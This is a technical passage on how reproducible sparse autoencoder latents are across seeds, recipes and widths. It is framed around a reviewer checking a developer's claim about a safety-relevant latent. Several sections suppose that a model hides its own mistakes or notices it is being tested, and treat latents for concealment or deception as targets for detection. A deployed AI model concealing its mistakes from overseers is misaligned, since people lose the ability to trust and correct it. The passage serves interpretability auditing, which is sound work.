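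*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis. For a label search, the reviewer can randomly swap which text in each pair counts as the concealment text, repeat the search many times, and count how many latents pass by chance. This baseline doesn't rule out latents that track a tone the concealment texts share. To test for those, the reviewer needs new texts by a different author in a different style.

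Statisticians have more formal methods for long lists of candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses one that gives each latent a decoy with the same correlations to other latents but no link to the label. The number of decoys that pass the test is then used to estimate the number of false positives. The paper could therefore state that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries were false positives. That limit applies to the whole list, so a reviewer can't use it to determine whether the one latent that resembles the developer's is a false positive.

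The reviewer's task is much easier when the developer discloses more about the feature. If the developer provides the decoder direction, the reviewer has one fixed target and can calculate how close an unrelated dictionary would come to it. If the developer also provides the feature's activations on text the reviewer chose, the reviewer can check the label and the match separately.

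## How much of a dictionary comes back when only the seed changes?

A reviewer who cannot find the developer's latent needs to know how often the developer would also fail to find it after retraining its own SAE. The cleanest way to measure this is to keep the model, layer, text, width and training recipe fixed and change only the seed. These experiments give a best case for the reviewer, because the reviewer also has to guess much of the recipe.

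### Pairs of dictionaries

The figures that later studies quote most often come from Paulo and Belrose, who circulated them in January 2025 and published them at ICLR 2026. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward network, which is part of a layer, in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under a strict rule that compares encoders as well as decoders, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

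Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and checked whether each latent had a counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. About 35% had none. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of returning in each new dictionary, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So latents must differ greatly in how often they return, ranging from almost never to nearly every time. The share with no counterpart fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

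These numbers are low partly because of the strict rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used a common recipe to train SAEs on images of handwritten digits. Across seeds, 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in the other dictionary, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule.

### The reappearance probability of a single latent

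Gerasimov and colleagues measured how easily each individual latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token, and trained on a billion tokens of web text in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues picked one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, counting any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match:

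reappearance probability ≈ (retrained dictionaries that contain a match) / (all retrained dictionaries)

A latent matched in 76 of the 95 dictionaries therefore has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.80. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (here, 91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

The mean was about 0.75, but the distribution had two humps, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, though these shares are approximate because another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting. With more training, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

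Gerasimov and colleagues' mean of 0.75 is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the numbers are compatible because the studies differ in the model, the dictionary width and the part of the model examined, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require encoders to agree. Both studies found that latents fall into a group that usually returns and a group that usually doesn't.

Estimating how likely one latent is to reappear takes many more training runs than estimating the average for a dictionary. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average. But if a latent appears in all of five retrained dictionaries, its probability of reappearing could still be as low as 0.55, because a latent with that probability would appear in all five about 5% of the time.

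### What the stable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether stable latents matter more to the model than unstable ones. They set N random stable latents to zero in one condition and 4N random unstable latents in the other. Removing equal numbers would have been unfair, because an average stable latent fires on 0.44% of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18%. With 4N, the unstable condition loses more firings than the stable one. They repeated this with ten random draws for each N, and measured how much explained variance the SAE lost and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it used the altered reconstruction.

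Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly hurt prediction. Removing far fewer stable latents harmed both much more. Stable latents therefore carry most of the information that reconstruction and prediction depend on. Part of the difference is probably because the stable group includes more of the latents that fire very strongly.

Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compared where latents fire. They ranked latents by energy (mean squared activation) in SAEs trained on three small language models at two widths. The weakest latents, which together held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between seeds, while the strongest, which held about 50%, accounted for 16–29%.

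These results are reassuring about a dictionary as a whole, but they don't show that an unstable latent is unimportant for safety. The masking test averages over ordinary web text, so removing a latent that fires only when a model hides a mistake would hardly change the average prediction, even though the latent could matter a great deal at that moment.

Stable and unstable latents also have different kinds of labels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' anchor SAE, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tro" or "wr", and typical stable ones to reflexive pronouns or expressions of purpose. GPT-5 was given only the explanations of 100 latents, half of them stable, and correctly classified 88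 as stable or unstable. A label such as "concealment" is more like those of the stable latents, which is a mild reason to expect such a latent to reappear when the seed changes. But this evidence is indirect, because GPT-2 is a small model that may represent little about concealment.

### Width, sparsity and training length

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents that reappeared under a new seed fell as they widened the dictionary or let more latents fire per token, and rose as they trained for longer.

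Very small dictionaries are highly repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-latent SAE from five seeds and found that, on average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched. But a dictionary that small is unlikely to have a latent for a specific safety concept.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results on sparsity in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

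Training length has a similarly large effect. Lim and colleagues looked at latents that matched in either both or neither of the other dictionaries. The share that matched in both rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion.

Undertraining may explain part of the effect of width, because a wider dictionary has more latents to train on the same text. On Pythia-410M, Liu compared dictionaries 1.3 to 10 times as wide as the effective dimension of the activations. Given enough training, all reached a mean maximum cosine of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. At a fixed budget, width can have opposite effects at different layers of the same model. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, the unstable share fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7.

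Two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M show how much reproducibility depends on the training recipe. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents had matches in both other dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook, who also used TopK SAEs but with 16,384 latents, found that fewer than 10% had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with any latent from another seed. When they added a small penalty on large weights, this share rose to about 50%, and the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed most of the latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one setting, and they suspect that much of the improvement came from the smaller effective width. A reviewer therefore can't apply a reproducibility figure from one recipe to an SAE trained with another, even on the same model.

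Most of these experiments also fed every SAE the same text in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries more alike. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared two SAEs that had the same starting weights but saw their training data in different orders. By the end of training, only 30% of latents had a nearest neighbour in the other dictionary with a cosine above 0.9. Between SAEs with different seeds, the figure was 20%. A reviewer's SAE will normally differ from the developer's in both starting weights and data order.

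### Do ReLU or TopK dictionaries repeat better?

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity. They suggested that the abrupt cutoff in TopK, where a tiny change can switch a latent on or off, may lead training runs to settle on different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues reached the same ranking, also on GPT-2:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
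|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

At a similar L0, the ReLU SAEs reconstruct the activations less well, so they may be more repeatable partly because they capture less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 have nearly the same explained variance, yet 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

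Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK SAEs matching more closely across seeds than ReLU SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the PW-MCC (the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing) was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57. On synthetic data with known features, TopK recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63, but they set the TopK SAE to use exactly the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

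Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries must have been less repeatable than Gerasimov and colleagues', because the difference in metrics cannot explain the reversal. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser ReLU SAE, 81% of latents had at least a 95% chance of finding a match with a cosine of 0.7 or more. Even if every other cosine were zero, the average best cosine would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54, which is above Song and colleagues' 0.47. PW-MCC's one-to-one pairing could lower that figure slightly, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that such pairing made almost no difference in their main setting.

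Dead and rarely active latents are a more promising explanation. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had many of them and that the distribution of cosines had a peak near zero. PW-MCC includes these latents in the average. If 40% of latents were dead and had cosines of about 0.16, roughly the chance level for Pythia-160M, while the rest averaged 0.70, PW-MCC would be 0.48. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs can't have had this problem, since fewer than 1% of their latents were unstable. They used an extra loss that trains dead latents, and they trained on twice as many tokens as Song and colleagues.

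Song and colleagues also did not compare the SAE types at equal sparsity. For each type, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was the sparsest they tried, with 20 active latents, and the best ReLU setting had the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so either type might have scored higher with a wider search. But on Gemma 2 2B, neither of the best settings was at the edge of its range, and TopK still scored clearly higher.

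The model may matter too. ReLU scored higher only on GPT-2, and TopK scored higher only on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Song and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs improved from 0.49 on Pythia-160M to 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, so the ranking of SAE types can change between models. The most likely explanation is that Song and colleagues' ReLU recipe left many latents dead or poorly trained, perhaps more so on the models they used. Testing this would require training ReLU and TopK SAEs on the same models at equal sparsity and scoring the live latents separately. Until then, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a dictionary is reproducible because of its type.

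### How much does frequency matter?

Song and colleagues also grouped matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

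Frequent latents matched more closely across seeds than rare ones, which had lower cosines on average. The rare latents' cosines also varied widely, and some matched very well. The rarest group contains less than 1% of the pairs, so PW-MCC could still be 0.82 despite that group's low cosines.

The trend may be somewhat exaggerated because Song and colleagues classify each pair of latents by the lower of its two frequencies. When the algorithm pairs two unrelated latents, one is often much rarer than the other, and the pair counts as rare even if the other latent is common. Bad matches therefore tend to end up in the low-frequency rows.

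A synthetic-data experiment by Song and colleagues suggests a reason for the trend that doesn't depend on this choice. They generated data from groups of features that appeared with different frequencies, and trained an SAE too small to learn them all. The number of latents assigned to a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34. A group ten times rarer than another would therefore get about 1/22 as many latents, and its features would have to compete for them.

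Other results show that, except among the rarest latents, frequency is a poor guide to whether a latent will return in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequent latents usually had no counterpart in any other dictionary, but that many latents without a counterpart fired more often than those that always returned. Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency predicts whether a latent is stable, using AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5, and frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2.

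This can be reconciled with Song and colleagues' table because Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. That cutoff removes everything in the table's two rarest rows, which have the lowest cosines. Very rare latents are probably less likely to return, but among latents that fire reasonably often, frequency predicts little.

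Lim and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call neighbour crowding. It is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding scored 0.82 on Pythia-70M, and a combination of six statistics, including crowding and frequency, scored 0.87. Crowded latents were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seemed to offer more interchangeable directions. Stable latents and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had correlations near zero. This suggests that crowded latents don't match by accident just because they have more neighbours.

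A developer can calculate crowding from a single dictionary, so it could report this number with each latent. Turning the number into a probability is harder. Lim and colleagues' combined predictor, fitted on Pythia-70M, scored about 0.82 or better on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after they rescaled the statistics to suit that model, and 0.41, which is worse than guessing, without rescaling.

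### How often would a safety-relevant latent return?

None of these seed experiments separately measured how often latents for deception, concealment or evaluation awareness return. Song and colleagues warn that features for infrequent behaviours may be less consistent, so researchers could overlook them, but they did not test this.

How often a safety-relevant latent fires also depends on the text. Web pages seldom show a model hiding its own mistake, but transcripts of an AI agent struggling with a coding task might show it more often. Suppose a concealment latent fires once per million tokens of the SAE's training text. It would then fire about 500 times in 500 million tokens, the amount used to train an SAE in Song and colleagues' experiments. That puts it in the rarest row of the table, where the mean cosine is 0.51, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. If it fired 100 times per million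 tokens, it would be in the middle row, where the mean is 0.84.

Even this estimate is only an average for latents of similar frequency. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, one latent might return in all 95 dictionaries and another in none, although both belong to a dictionary with a mean of 0.75. The most useful number for a reviewer is therefore the probability that the specific latent in the claim reappears. The developer is best placed to measure this, because it can rerun its recipe with new seeds and report how many of the new dictionaries contain the latent. It could also report how often the latent fires in the SAE's training text, so that the reviewer would at least know whether the latent is in the range where matches often fail.

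## Why can two equally good dictionaries differ?

A latent can be missing from a second training run because training stopped short of the best dictionary, in which case better training would lead both runs to the same dictionary. It can also be missing because several different dictionaries are equally good, and then better training wouldn't help. A reviewer who sees only the failed match can't tell which cause applies. Before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians worked out conditions under which the best dictionary is unique, but real activations don't meet most of them.

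### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose that a true dictionary A, whose m columns are directions, produces every activation y as

y = Aa

where the code a is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are not zero. Reordering the columns leaves every y the same, and so does stretching a column while shrinking its entries in the codes. "Unique" therefore always means unique apart from order and scale.

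Even someone who knows A may be unable to tell which code produced an activation. The spark condition excludes this:

if Aa₁ = Aa₂, and a₁ and a₂ are both k-sparse, then a₁ = a₂

This condition holds exactly when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition for k = 1, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2, because the activation (3, 4) has two codes. At most n vectors can be independent in n dimensions, so 2k can't exceed n. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so k can be at most 384.

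Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a dictionary with this property is recoverable from the right data. If the data contain enough different combinations of A's columns, any other dictionary of the same width that rebuilds all the data exactly with k-sparse codes must have the same directions as A. In symbols, write C(m, k) for the number of ways to pick k columns out of m. There are N = k × C(m, k)² codes a₁, …, a_N such that, for every A that satisfies the spark condition,

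if Aaᵢ = Bbᵢ for all i, and every bᵢ is k-sparse, then A = BPD and bᵢ = PDaᵢ

where P is a matrix that reorders and D is one that rescales. The rival dictionary B does not itself have to satisfy the spark condition, which an earlier uniqueness result had required.

The case k = 1 shows why the theorem holds. Each activation is then a multiple of one column of A. If B also uses one column per activation, it needs a column parallel to each column of A. Two columns of A can't share a column of B, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So each column of A matches a different column of B. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer apply the same idea to groups of k columns. With enough activations from one group, at least k of them must use the same k columns of B, so the two groups span the same space. A combinatorial lemma then shows that the individual columns match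 too.

Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to TopK SAEs. They replaced the spark condition with a round-trip test, in which the encoder must recover any k-sparse code f from the activation Af. If two different codes gave the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them, so an SAE that passes the test for all codes must satisfy the spark condition.

### Where real activations fall short

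**Exact sparsity.** A TopK SAE's own codes are k-sparse by construction. But the theorem also needs the activations to be sums of at most k true features, and nobody knows whether they are or what k would be. Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong k on synthetic data with 40 true features, eight of them active at a time. The SAE recovered the true directions best at k = 8. Recovery fell sharply for smaller k and slowly for larger k. (These activations had only eight dimensions, too few for the spark condition, so the SAE was working without the theorem's guarantee even at k = 8.)

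The TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment left about 11% of the variance unexplained. An error that far from zero allows dictionaries to have noticeably different directions. For example, if a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the feature's true direction, the best scaling of that latent leaves only 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the feature's squared length unexplained.

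**The theorem assumes enough varied data.** With 16,384 latents and k = 64, as in that experiment, its N is about 10³⁶³ examples. Hillar and Sommer also have a version for random codes, which needs k + 1 examples of every combination of k features, or about 10¹⁸² in total. The SAEs were trained on 10⁹ tokens. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest one. For k = 1, the formula gives m² examples, although the proof needs only m.

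Some gaps in the data would remain no matter how much text the researchers used. If two features always occur together at the same strength, one latent for their sum reconstructs the activations as well as two separate latents would, and the activations can't be used to tell the features apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore assumes in its uniqueness results that no two latents always fire together.

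**Distinct directions.** Two nearly parallel columns satisfy the spark condition, but a small reconstruction error is enough to confuse them. Results that tolerate error use a stricter requirement, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, z is any k-sparse code and δ is a small number. The decoder must roughly preserve the length of every sparse code, which it can't do if directions that fire together nearly coincide or cancel. Checking all combinations is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues check only those that arise in the SAE's own codes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says features in language models are probably too similar in direction for the classical results to apply. SAEs also have a specific problem. Their ReLU and TopK latents can add only positive multiples of their directions, so trained dictionaries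 often contain nearly opposite pairs. An exactly opposite pair would violate the spark condition even for k = 1.

Two SAEs with the same directions can still have latents that activate on different inputs, and a better encoder doesn't always prevent this. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

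### Separating data, uniqueness and optimisation

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about two SAEs, one trained on N activations and the other on a fixed random fraction of them. It makes four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same expected loss, because they use the same architecture, preprocessing and sparsity settings.
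- As the data grow, the loss on the sample approaches the expected loss for all possible SAEs at once.
- The optimiser gets ever closer to the lowest loss on its sample.
- Every SAE that minimises the expected loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from order, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

Under these assumptions, the dictionaries converge as N grows:

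min over reorderings P of ‖D₁ − D₂P‖ → 0

D₁ and D₂ are the two runs' decoder directions scaled to length 1, and the same holds for their encoders.

The proof combines two errors: s, the largest difference between the sample loss and the expected loss, and o, how far the trained SAE's sample loss is above the minimum. The trained SAE's expected loss is then at most 2s + o above the best possible. Let Δ be the smallest extra expected loss of any dictionary at least a distance ε from the best one. If 2s + o is less than Δ, the trained dictionary must be within ε of the best one.

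More data reduce s, and better optimisation reduces o. But if two different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, Δ is zero for small ε, and neither remedy guarantees that the runs will produce matching dictionaries. The argument applies to each run separately, so it should hold equally for a developer and a reviewer who use the same recipe with different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how closely SAEs with good reconstruction agree. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of latents passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference and 29% passed. Agreement between independent runs could be even lower, because the runs in this study may have shared starting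 weights. In two of the three example pairs that the paper lists, from ReLU SAEs, both latents have the same index number, which is very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights.

### Local optima

The loss of an SAE has more than one low point. Training starts from random weights and gradually reduces the loss, but it can end in a local optimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although a large change would improve it.

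Suppose the activations form four tight groups, two of which are fairly close together, and the SAE has four latents with one active at a time. The best dictionary has one latent per group. But if two latents start near the same group, they may split it, while a single latent settles midway between the two close groups. Any small change to a latent then raises the error. Only moving one of the two latents that share a group all the way to the close pair would lower it. Another seed may put the extra latent elsewhere, so two finished runs can produce different dictionaries.

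Researchers don't know how much of the disagreement between real dictionaries this explains. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off with longer training. Local optima and exact ties between dictionaries would both produce this plateau, so training length alone can't distinguish them.

Lowering the training loss further can even make a dictionary worse. When Song and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true features, the score for recovering the true directions rose to 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. This is likely because the sparsity penalty moves the minimum of the loss away from the true features. If so, even a perfect optimiser would give the wrong dictionary.

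### Too many latents, or too few

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a dictionary will almost always have the wrong number of latents. Song and colleagues studied both kinds of mismatch with TopK SAEs on synthetic data, with eight features active at a time. Recovery is the mean cosine between latents and the true features they match best, and agreement is the PW-MCC between two seeds:

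| Regime | True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compressive | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the redundant regime, the SAE finds the true features but has more latents than it needs, and many of the extra ones are near-duplicates. Different seeds produce different duplicates, so a latent may have no close counterpart in the other dictionary even though both dictionaries represent its feature well. The scores exaggerate the gap between recovery and agreement, because recovery averages only the 80 matched latents while agreement averages all 160. With real text, extra latents can also split a broad feature into narrower ones.

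In the compressive regime, there are ten features for every latent. Some features get no latent and others share one, and which ones do depends on the seed. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, with the same numbers of features and latents but 20-dimensional activations, the SAEs scored 0.74 on recovery and 0.62 on agreement. In so few dimensions, random directions would score nearly 0.7 on recovery and a little over 0.5 on agreement, so these dictionaries had little in common beyond what chance would give them.

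A single SAE can be in both regimes at once. Common features take up a disproportionate share of the latents, so they may have more than they need while rare features have none. Song and colleagues simulated this with 400,000 true features of very unequal frequency. With 80 latents, a latent's frequency was only weakly related to how well it matched across seeds, because the dictionary had room for only the most common features. With 10,000 latents, the match improved steadily with frequency. A reviewer's dictionary might therefore have several interchangeable latents for legal citations and none for concealment, even if the model represents both.

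### A tie between dictionaries

Two dictionaries can also tie exactly. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has three latents 120 degrees apart, with one active at a time. The SAE reconstructs each point from its nearest latent, which is at most 60 degrees away. If the angle between them is φ, the best multiple of the latent's direction leaves a squared error of sin²φ. This error averages 0.29 over the circle, so the SAE explains 71% of the variance. Rotating all three latents by 30 degrees gives a different dictionary that explains the same 71%, because the activations are spread evenly.

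Rotating all three latents together by 60 degrees leaves the error at 0.29, because the circle looks the same from every angle. But each old latent is now 60 degrees from two of the new ones and directly opposite the third. Its highest cosine similarity with any new latent is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so no latent matches.

The last column of this table shows what happens if the points instead sit in three tight clusters, exactly where the original latents point:

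| Rotation | Best cosine with original | Error, even circle | Error, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

With clusters, every rotation makes the dictionary worse, so there is a single best one. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, Δ is above zero for the clusters and zero for the circle.

The dictionary still isn't unique when two latents can fire at once. Whatever the rotation, two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them with zero error and an exactly 2-sparse code, so even unlimited data can't single out one dictionary. The spark condition for uniqueness fails because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

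The example also shows how measures of matching can mislead. After the 60-degree rotation, each new latent is exactly opposite an old one, but PW-MCC ignores signs, so it would give the two dictionaries a perfect score of 1. A signed cosine avoids that mistake but has another weakness. If each seed produces a random rotation, all three latents match with a cosine of at least 0.7 about 76% of the time. With four latents spaced 90 degrees apart, each is always within 45 degrees of a counterpart, so all four match every time, even though their positions are just as arbitrary. A latent can therefore count as stable because its dictionary covers a small region densely, even if the model has no feature in that exact direction.

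### Shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues investigated whether unstable latents in GPT-2 dictionaries behave like the latents on the circle, changing individually while the region they cover stays the same. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions uses. In equal-sized samples, stable latents used about 80% of the 768 dimensions, while unstable ones used 59% to 65%.

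The r dimensions that best captured one SAE's unstable latents captured those of other SAEs nearly as well as the other SAEs' own best r dimensions did. A classifier that learned to pick out one SAE's unstable latents from their directions also worked almost as well on SAEs trained with other seeds. So unstable latents tend to occupy the same region in every run.

But the region is large, at about 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random direction would on average have about 65% of its squared length inside a 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations. So if the developer's concealment latent lay mostly in the space covered by the reviewer's unstable latents, that would be very weak evidence that the reviewer had found it.

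Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations with 32 dimensions and 100 true features to show that shared regions can cause instability. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly from every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the space they spanned was more similar across seeds than chance would explain.

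That 25% is lower than the circle example would suggest, since four evenly spaced latents in the plane would always match. The learned latents must have been few, bunched together, or pointing partly out of the plane. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to make latents unstable but, as the paper acknowledges, not that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

### Concepts that form curved surfaces

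Real activations contain shapes like the circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote texts that varied one concept at a time and recorded the activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Such curved, low-dimensional shapes are called manifolds. They also affect behaviour, since gradually moving the activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" smoothly changed the model's next-word probabilities.

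An SAE has only straight directions, so it has to cover a curved surface with several latents. In principle, a small fixed group could span the space that contains the surface, or each latent could cover its own patch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two in SAEs of five types, with many partly redundant latents spread over each surface. For the surface representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that responded to the decade.

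Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains much of the instability between runs, because one surface has many equally good tilings. They do not test this by comparing seeds, so it remains a plausible hypothesis for language models. It probably applies more to concepts that vary by degree than to concepts with distinct values, such as days of the week. The seven days act like the clusters in the circle example and give latents a natural place to settle.

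Safety concepts may well be of that kind, since a model can be more or less suspicious that it is being tested, and an answer can conceal more or less. An automated search by Bhalla and colleagues found surfaces for political bias and for uncertainty in scientific measurements, so abstract concepts of degree can take this form. If concealment does too, the developer and the reviewer could each have several latents for different ranges of it, with no close match between the two sets. Comparing the latents' directions wouldn't show which ones belong together. In tests on colours, days and temperature, statistics on which latents fire together correctly grouped the latents of one surface, but decoder cosines did not.

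### Do unique features exist?

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Song and colleagues attribute to Paulo and Belrose the view that SAE latents are a pragmatic decomposition, one of many useful ways to divide up the activations. On this view, a failed match is weak evidence about the model, and developers should make claims about regions or groups of latents. Song and colleagues argue instead that much higher consistency is achievable and that researchers should demand it. If unique features exist, a failed match means that at least one of the two dictionaries is inadequate.

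The disagreement is partly about whether more definite features underlie unstable latents. In the synthetic test with the shared plane, they did. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations in which exactly one unstable latent fired, added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the 20 true features than the original latents were. So unique features can exist even when ordinary training gives different results with every seed. But the method required knowing that there were 20 features, and nobody knows the number for a real model.

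Some training results also support the optimistic view. Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE and obtained lower reconstruction error and more stable dictionaries, which suggests that poor training causes some of the usual disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues started new SAEs from the latents that had reappeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable latents. Yet some of these starting latents became less reproducible during the further training, so the loss puts some pressure on SAEs to learn directions that don't repeat across runs.

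Each view is probably right about some latents. About half of the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run. Dense tiling is unlikely to explain most of these, because there are 768 dimensions to cover, so many probably reflect something specific in the model. For the rest, especially concepts of degree, there may be no single correct direction.

A more drastic remedy is to change the language model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE while keeping the decoder directions close to perpendicular, so that the features are easier to recover uniquely. A developer could do this before making claims about its model, but a reviewer who did it afterwards would be testing a different model from the one in the claim.

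## How does dictionary width change which features appear?

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has, and the reviewer often has to guess the width the developer used. In a dictionary of a different width, the developer's latent may be split into several narrower latents, merged into a broader one, or missing, even if the model has one true set of features and nothing went wrong in either training run.

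### Four effects of width

In a wider dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model. The 512-latent SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent SAE had three. One fired mainly on letters in base64 strings, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

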